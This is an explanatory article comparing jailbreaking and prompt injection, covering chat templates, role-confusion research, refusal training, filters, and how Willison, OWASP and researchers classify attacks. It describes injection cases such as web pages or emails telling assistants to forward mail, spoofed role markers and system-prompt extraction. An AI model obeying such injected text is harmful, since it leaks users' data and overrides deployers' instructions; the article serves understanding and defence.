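# Jailbreaking and prompt injection: getting past a model's learned refusals and overriding its instructions

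## How chat models learn to refuse and how they receive instructions

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are two ways to make a large language model behave in ways that the people responsible for it did not intend. Large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that compute how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Safety training is the part of training that teaches a model to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give what it was taught to refuse. Prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions from untrusted text that has become part of a trusted prompt. The user types these instructions in direct injection, while in indirect injection they arrive in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, an assistant summarising a web page might find an instruction there to forward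 the user's mail.

The names "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" both come from older kinds of hacking. "Jailbreaking" meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions from an iPhone or a games console, and the word may go back to tools for escaping a walled-off "jail" on Unix systems. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The security company Preamble reported the flaw in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to OpenAI on 3 May of that year, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. The name became widely known in September, when the software developer Simon Willison proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison (2022) compared the attack to SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command and the text changes what the command does. He has since credited a Twitter user,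 @himbodhisattva, with coining the term on 13 May 2022, and has argued that it should not be used as another word for jailbreaking.

### One sequence of tokens

A model receives a conversation as a single list of numbers, not as separate messages. Software called a tokenizer makes this list by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replacing each token with its number. The model then predicts which token comes next.

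In a working application, that list usually contains text from several sources. The developer writes a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The user writes a question. The list also includes the model's earlier replies and, if the application can search the web or open files, the results. A formatting rule called a chat template joins the pieces and labels each one with a role: system, user, assistant (the model's replies) or tool (material from outside).

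A chat template combines the developer's instruction and the user's question into one flat sequence. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the system prompt tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts a marker before each message to open the turn and another after it to close the turn. It ends the sequence with a marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there until it generates a closing marker itself.

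The markers are conventions set in training. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that model families use quite different token sequences for the same role, depending on the template each model was trained with. Some templates omit a role altogether. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) used a system prompt in its experiments with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 but not with Google's Gemma 2, because Gemma 2's template has no system role.

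The one real safeguard here is that the markers are special tokens, which only the template can insert. If a user or a web page supplies the same characters, the tokenizer turns them into ordinary text. The list therefore always shows accurately who supplied what. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network of only two layers could recover this information by looking back to the latest special token and the role name that follows it.

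But nothing in the standard design makes a model use that method. Models learn roles from example conversations, where other cues usually point to the same role as the markers. For example, short requests mostly come from users, and blocks of structured data mostly come from tools. A model that relies on such cues makes almost no errors in training, so training does little to correct it. Lambert writes that modern models follow the chat format "with perfect consistency". That is a fair description of ordinary use, but a model that relies on these cues can misjudge the role when a passage's style and label disagree.

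Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internals to see which of the two prevails. They took neutral web text, wrapped identical passages in the markers of five roles, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the roles apart from the model's representations, the lists of numbers that encode the text at a given layer. Because the wording was the same in every role, this trained the probe only on the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the private reasoning of the model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. With all markers removed, the figure was 83%. It was 85% again when the whole conversation was put inside user markers, even though the reasoning was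 then labelled as user input.

Ye and colleagues conclude that style decides how a model encodes the source of a text. Edelman and colleagues think style is only part of the explanation. They asked models directly who had sent a given passage. Some tests used misleading style, and others used neutral text with imitation markers made of ordinary characters. Style hardly ever misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did, while GPT-5.4 went wrong more often over style. When the researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading style, it still failed on imitations of its own family's markers. Training it to resist imitation markers gave no protection against misleading style. The two groups disagree about which cues matter, but both find that the models they tested do not reliably go by the genuine markers.

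A programmer can prevent injection in a database by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the text cannot alter the command. In 2022, Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he thought this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the architecture then in use. Role labels do not provide this separation, although they may appear to. A developer sends the system prompt and the user's message in separate fields, but the template then joins the fields into one list.

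Developers rely on further training to teach models an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank anything in a tool's output. Some researchers have tried changing the model's architecture, for example by attaching a role signal to every token or giving each role its own stream. Edelman and colleagues note that these researchers reported better resistance to injection but did not test it against imitation markers.

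### How a model learns to refuse

A model fresh from its first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, has no habit of refusing, or even of answering. Lambert's illustration is a model that meets the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the recipe that turned GPT-3 into an assistant, and later recipes build on it:

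1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on imitating them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project and used about 13,000 prompts at this step.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. This took 33,000 prompts.
3. The assistant generates answers to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant towards higher scores.

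The last two steps make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. This training teaches a model to refuse only if the examples and rankings favor refusals. For its open model Llama 2, Meta collected prompts designed to draw out harmful content, paired them with safe answers, and added these pairs to the training data for the first step. It then trained a reward model specifically for safety and used harder adversarial prompts in the reinforcement learning (*Llama 2*, 2023).

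The reward model gives each answer a single score. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. When d is 2, the probability is about 88%. If the people ranking answers consistently prefer a polite refusal to instructions for making a weapon, the refusal ends up with the higher score.

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model π that maximises

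E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In words, this is the expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The symbols mean the following:

- x is a prompt from the training set, and y is a reply that the model generates to it.
- π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives reply y to prompt x.
- π₀ is the model as it stood when this step began.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the reply.
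- E is the average over training prompts and over the replies that π generates.
- KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the same replies. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge.
- β is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty.

The penalty is there because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgement. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used an early version of this objective to teach GPT-2 to write in a given style and to summarise. They explain that the penalty keeps the model within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. Without it, a model trained to write cheerful text can start producing incoherent text that scores well.

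The objective has an exact solution. The best π multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. As an invented example, suppose that only two replies are possible, the starting model is ten times as likely to comply with a request as to refuse it, β is 1, and refusing scores 5 points more than complying. The odds shift by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, to roughly 15 to 1 in favour of refusing, which leaves compliance a probability of about 6%. Real training only approximates this solution, but it too makes the forbidden answer unlikely without removing the model's ability to produce it. The objective also averages only over the prompts in the training set, so it does not cover requests in unfamiliar wording. This is one reason why rewording can defeat a learned refusal.

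Later safety training adds to this recipe. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) mentions that the makers of GPT-4 and Claude already used AI feedback alongside human preferences. With AI feedback, a model compares the answers, often against a list of written principles, and can cheaply cover many more cases than contractors could. Some models reason step by step before answering, and some developers train these models to work through a written safety policy as they reason, so that they learn to apply a rule as well as to imitate its results. Recipes have also grown longer. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, sometimes with separate specialist models whose skills the developers merge at the end. Outsiders often cannot tell which stage taught a model a particular refusal.

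### Trained refusals and written rules

All of this training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A trained refusal therefore operates in every application and needs no system prompt. By contrast, a rule such as "discuss only our company's products" exists as a few tokens in the context, the text the model is currently processing, and is gone when the developer deletes the line. Probably nobody trained the model on that particular rule, so the rule depends on the general tendency to follow system prompts that the model learned in training.

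The Llama 2 developers used a technique called context distillation to train the effect of a safety instruction into the model's weights. They put an instruction in front of prompts, telling the model that it was a safe and responsible assistant, and collected the safer answers that resulted. Then they trained the model on those answers without the instruction, so that it tended to answer more safely even when the instruction was absent.

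The distinction is not perfectly clean, since models also learn to follow system prompts, but it can be measured. Edelman and colleagues gave models malicious tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for assistants that use tools. They presented each task both as a request from the user and as text in a tool's output that imitated the user. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 34.8% of the tasks when the user asked and 22.0% when the request came through the tool. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% and 47.8%. Apart from plain failures, the tasks a model did not carry out for the user are ones it refuses whoever asks. The gap between a model's two figures is the share of tasks it declined because of where the instruction came from, which was only 2 percentage points for GPT-5.4. The test favoured the attacker, who could insert any text into the tool's output, whereas real tools may strip out suspicious characters.

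Trained refusals are also a matter of degree, because training can make a model refuse more often but can't guarantee that it always will. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

### Filters around the model

Many services also run separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Wei and colleagues treat these as a different safety mechanism from training, though users can easily miss the difference. A refusal is a reply that the model generates token by token, like any other. When a filter intervenes, the user may see an error or a stock message. The model may never have received the request, or it may have written a full answer that the filter withheld.

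Other checks use probes, which read the model's internal representations but take no part in writing the reply. Edelman and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of probes to flag injected instructions in Claude Opus 5. They also propose a probe that compares the role the model has internally assigned to each passage with its true role, which the surrounding software always has on record.

A test of a commercial service measures the model and its filters together, so a low attack success rate may be due mostly to the filters, not the model's own refusals. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it themselves gets the trained refusals but none of the filters a hosted service would add.

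## The view that jailbreaking and prompt injection are separate attacks

People who regard jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate attacks say that a jailbreak gets past a model's trained refusals, while an injection overrides its written rules. Willison (2024) argued for this view in a 5 March post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, because he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

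### Willison's test

Willison defines jailbreaking as an attack on the model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted input to its developer's trusted prompt. By this definition, there is no prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text have been joined.

The best argument for treating the two as separate is that each can happen without the other. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer, with no system prompt and no web pages or files for it to read, can still jailbreak it. But they cannot inject it, on Willison's test, because there are no instructions from anyone else to override. Now suppose a company builds an email assistant on a model that never learned to refuse anything. Nobody can jailbreak this model, because it has no refusals to get past, but an incoming email can still inject an instruction to forward the company's sales figures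 to a stranger.

Willison uses the second situation to answer people who dismiss prompt injection because they dislike safety filters and want uncensored models. Even they would not want an assistant that emails their password resets to an attacker. He also warns developers about products marketed as detecting prompt injection but trained on jailbreaks. Such a product might block a request for a napalm recipe but let through the email about the sales figures, which contains nothing offensive. He gives this as an illustration, without test results for any product.

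The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar definition in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C places the fault in the application, because developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the two. He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. The term fits the email attack well, because the attacker uses the assistant's access to someone else's mail, but it fits jailbreaking less well, because a person who jailbreaks a chatbot usually gains an answer and not anyone else's access.

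### The Learn Prompting retraction

A month before Willison's post, Sander Schulhoff publicly withdrew his definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking. Schulhoff founded Learn Prompting, a site that teaches people to write prompts, and ran HackAPrompt, a competition in which thousands of people attacked language models. He had thought of prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and of jailbreaking as tricking it into breaking a company's terms of service, usually through a chatbot. Under those definitions, jailbreaking was a subset of prompt injection.

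Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, describes the exchange on X that changed his mind. Riley Goodside, who had publicised prompt injection in 2022, posted a new attack that used invisible text. A user called Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it was really prompt injection. Goodside explained how he distinguished the two, and Pliny answered that they had been using a definition from Lakera, an AI security company. Willison replied that he disagreed with Lakera's definition, and later pointed out that the HackAPrompt paper had also got it wrong. Schulhoff, who had led the writing of that paper, agreed. He said he had read hundreds of papers and posts without finding a clear definition, so he had made one up from what seemed to be the community's consensus.

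The retraction is good evidence of how loosely people were using the terms. It is weaker evidence that Willison's definitions are right, because Schulhoff credits Willison's own comment with persuading him.

Schulhoff now defines prompt injection much as Willison does, as overriding the original instructions in a prompt with untrusted input. In Schulhoff's example, a website that recommends books asks visitors to describe their personality, and a visitor instead types an instruction to write a threat against the president. For jailbreaking, he imagines a user asking ChatGPT for the same threat directly, with no system prompt. The two examples show that either attack can produce the same output. But the first probably involves jailbreaking too, since the visitor would have to get past a safety-trained model's refusal to write the threat.

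His new definition of jailbreaking was still too broad because it covered getting a model to do or say "unintended things through prompting", which would include making a translation app write poetry. A revised version, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), narrows the definition to bypassing a model's safety mechanisms. The same page claims that jailbreak prompts involve no developer instructions. Taken literally, that would mean nobody could jailbreak a product that has a system prompt, as many chat products do. It is more accurate to say that a jailbreak does not require developer instructions.

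### Rules, attackers and victims

A jailbreak breaks a rule set by the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Meta. An injection usually breaks one set by whoever built the application. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put this difference in formal terms for agents, which are models that can take actions through tools. They write O for the set of objectives that an agent may pursue at all. If o is the objective in the user's prompt, their definitions come out as follows:

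- **Jailbreak:** o is not in O. The user wants something that the agent should refuse in every context, such as instructions for weaponising anthrax.
- **Direct injection:** o is in O, but it conflicts with the objective in the system prompt. For example, a customer asks for a pricing algorithm that the company has told its agent to keep secret. An internal auditor might be entitled to make the same request.
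- **Indirect injection:** the instruction behind an action comes from a source that the system has not authenticated, and the action does not serve o. An email that gets an assistant to send out customer data meets both conditions. A recipe page that tells a cooking assistant to bake at 350°F meets only the first, so it is harmless.

Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent secure against jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to direct injection. This follows from the definitions, because a model could refuse every request outside O and still follow the customer's instructions over the company's on a request inside O.

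Siu and colleagues define indirect injection more narrowly than Willison does, and their definition excludes one of their own examples of a security violation. In that example, a recipe page includes an instruction telling the cooking assistant which of the user's payment cards to charge for the ingredients. They call this a security violation because only the user should choose the card. But they also accept that buying the ingredients serves the user's objective, so the example fails the second condition of their definition. It is an injection by Willison's test because untrusted text has changed how the assistant carries out a trusted prompt.

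Where a rule is held also affects who can repair it. Only someone with access to the weights can retrain a refusal, and for a commercial model that means its developer. An application's developer can rewrite the system prompt at any time and limit which tools the assistant may use.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user. In an indirect injection, the attacker is someone who wrote a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) add in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it. But this contrast does not separate jailbreaking from direct injection, where the user is also the attacker. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) groups those two together, apart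 from indirect injection, because in both the instruction comes from an authenticated user.

A prompt injection can happen without an attacker. In June 2024 Willison described a developer's chatbot that answered questions from the documentation for Willison's own software. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The documentation included an example prompt telling a model to play a gerbil, and the chatbot's search, which always returned the closest match, however poor, had added that example to the prompt. Willison called this an accidental indirect prompt injection. His test depends on how the text was combined, so it doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

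*Beware EviLLM* (2026) observes that in many cases it is unclear who the victim of a jailbreak is. Willison argued in 2024 that jailbreaking also had lower stakes than prompt injection. He saw an embarrassing screenshot as the most common risk, and he did not think he had heard of a real case in which a jailbreak had enabled a crime. The harm from injection depends on what the application can do. A translation app without tools or private data might only end up talking like a pirate, whereas an assistant with access to email can leak or delete messages.

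The claim about low stakes has become harder to defend. Willison (2026) covered a dispute that began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by cutting off all customers. It believed the order was a response to a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read the government's report, said that Fable had refused to review some code for security problems but had agreed to fix it. She considered this normal behaviour for a model that helps defenders. The report of a jailbreak disrupted the work of uninvolved customers, whether or not one had occurred.

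The two attacks also differ in how a tester recognises success. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) starts with a plainly worded hazardous request, called a seed prompt, and records whether the model gives a violating answer. It then transforms the request with an attack technique and measures how much the model's safety declines. In this test, the violation is in the answer itself. A successful injection, however, can produce an ordinary action. Forwarding sales figures is correct if the user asked for it but a breach if the instruction came from an incoming email, so a tester has to know the source of the instruction.

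### A bookshop assistant

Consider an invented online bookshop whose assistant runs on a commercial model. The shop's system prompt tells the assistant to discuss only books, and the assistant can read customers' reviews of the shop's products. Four things could go wrong:

| What happens | Rule that fails | Attacker | On Willison's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A customer gets the assistant to discuss football | The shop's rule, in the system prompt | The customer | Direct injection |
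| (b) A customer reframes a request that the model learned to refuse, and gets an answer | The model developer's rule, in the weights | The customer | Jailbreak, no injection |
| (c) A product review carries an instruction to recommend a rival shop, and the assistant does so | The shop's authority over what its assistant recommends | The reviewer | Indirect injection |
| (d) Text in a review causes a trained refusal to fail | The model developer's rule, and the shop's authority over its assistant | The reviewer | Injection, and also a jailbreak |

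In (a), the model's safety training doesn't cover football. If the shop deleted its system prompt, the model would discuss football with anyone who asked, so there would be no restriction to attack.

For (b), suppose the customer presents the request as a question about a novel's plot, so that the conversation stays on books and the shop's rule holds. The shop's prompt and the customer's message are still joined in one sequence, but the joining does not matter to the attack, since the customer would face the same trained refusal if the shop deleted its system prompt. Willison's test rules out injection where there is no joining, but joining alone does not make an attack an injection; the joining must also matter to the attack. If the customer got the forbidden answer without mentioning the novel, the shop's rule about books would fail too, and the incident would involve both attacks.

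The assistant in (c) may stay on the subject of books throughout. It might recommend the right novel and then send the customer elsewhere to buy it. The rule it breaks may not appear in the system prompt, because the shop expects its assistant to take instructions from the shop and its customers and to treat reviews as information. No safety training is involved, since recommending a shop is harmless in itself. The shop loses a sale, and the customer gets advice from someone with a hidden interest.

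In (d), a review might make the assistant insult customers in language the model learned never to use. That one review would both override the shop's instructions and defeat a trained refusal.

### Three hard cases

**A user who overrides the system prompt.** Willison counts (a) as an injection, and his standard example is a user who gets a translation app to talk like a pirate. But the word "untrusted" fits a customer less well than it fits a product review. The assistant exists to follow customers' instructions about most things, so it cannot treat their messages purely as data. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises several vendors' documents as a fuller ranking than the basic instruction hierarchy. Safety rules from the model's maker come first, while web pages, tool outputs and text quoted inside a user's message have no authority. The ranking is not a standard, and vendors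 differ on parts of it.

By this ranking, the customer in (a) exceeds the authority they have, while the reviewer in (c) has none. Someone who holds Willison's view can still call both attacks injections, because both override the shop's instructions, but cannot also claim that jailbreaking and injection always differ in who attacks and who is harmed. A direct injection has the same attacker as a jailbreak but breaks the same kind of rule as an indirect injection.

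The ranking also helps with a gap in the wording of Willison's definition, which mentions only a prompt written by an application's developer. Suppose a user pastes an email into a model with no system prompt and asks for a summary, but the model follows an instruction in the email instead. Damianakis and Psounis count this as an injection because the email has overridden the user's request. Willison's example of the email assistant suggests that he would agree. Even without a system prompt, then, a model is safe from injection only if it has no outside text to read.

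**A safety rule that exists only in the system prompt.** Suppose the bookshop adds a rule to the system prompt against giving advice about doses of medicine, and the model has no trained refusal on the subject. A customer gets the advice anyway. By Willison's test this is an injection, because the customer's text was joined to a prompt that contained the rule. He acknowledges that many chat applications implement safety features this way. In January 2025, for instance, the system prompt of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, included instructions to refuse tasks related to weapons, gambling and song lyrics.

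Researchers who classify attacks by the attacker's objective would reach the opposite conclusion. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes injection as hijacking an application's task, and jailbreaking as bypassing safety guardrails to produce content that violates a policy. By that standard, the customer has jailbroken the assistant. Brodt and colleagues would agree, because they count limits stated in a system prompt among those a jailbreak defeats. They also treat injection and jailbreaking as distinct, so researchers who accept the separation can still classify the same attack differently.

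Willison's answer is useful because it points to the text that failed, which the shop can change. But outsiders often cannot apply it, because someone who sees only the reply cannot tell whether the failed rule was in the prompt, the weights or both. The shop could find out by removing the rule from the prompt and asking again in plain terms. If the model still refuses, its training covers the subject too.

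Case (d), in which outside text defeats a trained refusal, looks like the strongest objection to the view, because a single piece of text is both an injection and a jailbreak. The usual reply is that one incident can involve two attacks. Willison accepts this in his post, noting that people can sometimes jailbreak a model through prompt injection.

Brodt and colleagues develop the reply by treating the two as steps. In their account, injection places an attacker's instruction in the model's context, by whatever route, and jailbreaking gets the model to act on it despite a limit that would otherwise have stopped it. Injection may be enough if the model would carry out the instruction anyway, as in (c), but the attacker needs both steps if the model would refuse, as in (d). Brodt and colleagues admit that the boundary between the steps is often unclear in practice, partly because one passage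 of text can accomplish both.

Damianakis and Psounis explain why such overlap is to be expected. They define a jailbreak by its goal and target, which is to obtain content that the model learned to refuse, and an injection by its method, which is to override trusted instructions with an attacker's text. An incident can therefore meet both definitions, and neither category contains the other. OWASP, which publishes widely used security guidance, instead defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

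The reply succeeds, but it limits what "separate" can mean. Anyone recording incidents has to ask separately whether untrusted text overrode a trusted instruction and whether a trained refusal failed, because a scheme that puts each incident in exactly one category will misdescribe cases like (d).

The two attacks also overlap in their wording, because the same technique can serve either one. Damianakis and Psounis assembled 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets of prompt injections. They left out jailbreak benchmarks that consist of harmful requests with no system prompt or developer's rules to override, but kept techniques that began in jailbreak research, such as giving the model a persona, because attackers use them in injections as well. Ye and colleagues' study of role confusion raises the possibility that both attacks exploit the same weakness in the model.

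## The view that jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection, and how OWASP and MITRE classify both

People who emphasize what jailbreaks and prompt injections have in common treat jailbreaking as one kind of prompt injection. In both, someone crafts text to make the model misbehave, and the text reaches the model as part of one sequence of tokens. Either attack can also do the same damage to a company that runs a chatbot. A customer who gets past a trained refusal might get the chatbot to give out another customer's address, and so might a stranger who hides an instruction in a product review.

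The best-known catalogue to classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The list has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents. OWASP's categories therefore affect the way many companies record an attack.

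A list of ten needs broad categories. For the first edition, OWASP (2023) gathered a team of nearly 500 experts, who wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting. OWASP again used broad categories in 2026, when it put several newer attacks under existing entries. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list without improving it.

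A broad category also helps at the start of an investigation, when the developer may not know whether the rule that failed was in the system prompt or in the model's weights. If one entry covers both, the developer can file the incident straight away. The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters less to developers who assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions. OWASP recommends that assumption in its 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. These developers design their applications to limit what the model can reach, and the limits hold whichever attack succeeds.

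Jailbreaks and injections reach the model through the same input, but this is a weaker reason to put them in one category. It helps explain injection, because a model that reads everything as one sequence can mistake a reviewer's text for an instruction from the shop. A jailbreak doesn't require that mistake, since the model may correctly treat a forbidden request as the customer's and still answer it.

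### How OWASP defines jailbreaking

Prompt injection is the top risk in OWASP's 2025 list. The entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, defines a prompt injection vulnerability as one in which user prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. The text need not be visible or readable to a person, as long as the model processes it. In the full document, published in November 2024, OWASP (2024) adds that "Jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection" in which an attacker's inputs make the model "disregard its safety protocols entirely".

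Willison's test requires that someone has joined untrusted text to a trusted prompt, but OWASP's definition does not. When someone jailbreaks an open model on their own computer, with no system prompt, OWASP would therefore call it a prompt injection and Willison would not. They disagree only about what the term "prompt injection" should cover.

OWASP's examples of prompt injection cover a wide range of cases. In one, an attacker tells a support chatbot to ignore its guidelines and search private records. In another, hidden instructions in a web page cause an assistant to leak the user's conversation. A third involves no attacker. A company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI, and an unsuspecting applicant triggers it by using a model to polish a résumé. OWASP also includes attacks that append a seemingly meaningless string to a prompt, a technique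 that MITRE's catalogue, described below, lists under jailbreaking.

One unclear point in OWASP's definition is the word "entirely". Read literally, the definition would exclude a jailbreak that gets a single forbidden answer from a model that goes on refusing everything else. OWASP presumably did not mean that, since it would leave out many of the attacks that people call jailbreaks.

The other is whose intentions decide what counts as "unintended". Infosecurity Magazine's paraphrase of the 2026 definition refers to behaviour that the application's developer did not intend. That works well for a chatbot on a company's website, but less well for the person with an open model on their own computer, who is the nearest thing to a developer and intends the result. On a strict reading, that person's jailbreak would not count as prompt injection, and jailbreaking would no longer be simply a subset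 of it.

OWASP also distinguishes the two in the same paragraph that merges them. It says application developers can reduce prompt injection through their system prompts and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks takes continuing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. People who keep the two apart make the same point about who can fix which failure. A company that classifies both under LLM01 still has to work out which one it is dealing with.

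### Three editions, three versions

OWASP's account of jailbreaking has changed since the first edition. In 2023, OWASP used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, in which a malicious user overwrites or reveals the system prompt. Under this definition, a jailbreak targeted the developer's instructions rather than the model's safety training. A customer who got a bookshop's assistant to discuss football against the shop's instructions would have jailbroken it, but getting weapons instructions from a model with no system prompt would not have counted, because there was no prompt to overwrite or reveal.

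The 2025 edition changed the target of jailbreaking to the model's safety protocols. It also stopped equating jailbreaking with direct injection, so a jailbreak could now come from a web page or a file as well as from the user. The new definition is closer to how researchers use the term, and it covers the case where a product review causes a trained refusal to fail.

OWASP published the current edition on 3 August 2026. According to Respan's summary, it treats jailbreaking as a type of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols. The summary defines direct injection as input from a user or someone with the same access. If the summary is accurate, OWASP still classes jailbreaking as prompt injection but has again limited it to what the user types. OWASP would then class the product review, which defeats a safety rule, as an indirect injection rather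 than a jailbreak.

Respan is a vendor paraphrasing the new edition, so its account is weaker evidence than the 2025 text. OWASP's own page for the new edition (2026) mentions updated rankings, wider coverage of threats and research on real incidents, but not jailbreaking. OWASP called jailbreaking a form of prompt injection in 2025 and probably still does. It may now exclude jailbreaks that arrive in outside material, but Respan may have simplified the wording on this point.

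Real Python, a site that teaches programming, defines injection much as Willison does and warns readers that OWASP "folds one into the other" by treating jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The warning is useful because a security report's count of "prompt injections" could include jailbreaks or exclude them.

### What LLM02 and LLM07 refer to

A jailbreak can also seem to belong under OWASP's LLM02 entry when it exposes private data, or under LLM07 when it exposes the system prompt. Both identifiers have changed meaning because OWASP renumbers its list whenever the ranking changes. The 2023 and 2025 names below come from OWASP's documents. The 2026 names come from an article that SC Media, a security news outlet, produced in partnership with OWASP.

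| Edition | LLM02 | LLM07 | Entry for exposed private data | Entry for a leaked system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (version 1.1) | Insecure Output Handling | Insecure Plugin Design | LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure | None of its own; part of LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| 2025 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | System Prompt Leakage | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage |
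| 2026 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Misinformation | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure |

The 2023 entries concerned the software around the model. Insecure Output Handling meant passing the model's output to another program without checking it. For example, a model might produce JavaScript that runs in a user's browser. OWASP later renamed this entry Improper Output Handling and ranked it fifth in 2025 and tenth in 2026. Insecure Plugin Design covered add-ons that accepted unsafe input or did too little to control access. It no longer has its own entry, and according to Respan, its contents are now covered by Excessive Agency, which deals with what a model has permission to do, and Supply Chain, which deals with where its components come from.

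An identifier without a year can therefore be ambiguous. "LLM07" might mean an unsafe plugin, a leaked system prompt or a false answer, depending on the edition.

None of these entries is OWASP's category for jailbreaking. Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) covers a result, confidential information reaching someone who should not have it, whether through an attack or by accident. Infosecurity Magazine describes a typical case that involves no attack, in which users enter personal or financial data by mistake and the system later exposes it to someone else. A jailbreak that obtains instructions for making a weapon, on the other hand, may reveal no private data. OWASP includes the disclosure of sensitive information among the possible results of prompt injection (LLM01), so an incident can belong under LLM01 for what the attacker did and under LLM02 for what it led to.

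System Prompt Leakage is also often the result of an attack. OWASP lists exposure of the system prompt among the outcomes of injection, and a leaked prompt can help with further attacks. In one scenario from OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, a system prompt forbids offensive content, external links and running code. An attacker extracts the prompt, which is the only step that counts as leakage, then uses an injection to get past its rules and run code on the company's system.

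OWASP added the entry because many developers had assumed that users could not see their system prompts, and incidents had proved them wrong. OWASP warns that a system prompt is not a secret and that developers should not use it as a security control. Someone who uses an application for long enough can work out many of the prompt's rules from what the application does and does not answer, even without seeing the exact words.

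OWASP illustrates this with a banking chatbot whose system prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. If a customer who learns about the limit can then get around it, the bank's main mistake was relying on a language model, instead of its payment software, to enforce the limit, and the leak is secondary. Storing passwords in a system prompt is a similar mistake, even if nobody has found them yet.

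The warning also applies to a safety rule that exists only in a system prompt, such as a shop's ban on advice about doses of medicine. Researchers disagree about whether a user who defeats the rule has carried out a jailbreak or an injection. OWASP's advice implies that the shop should not have relied on the prompt to enforce it. This conflicts slightly with LLM01:2025, where OWASP's first suggested measure is to write the model's limits into the system prompt. The two recommendations are consistent if the prompt guides the model's ordinary behaviour and other software enforces the rules that must never fail.

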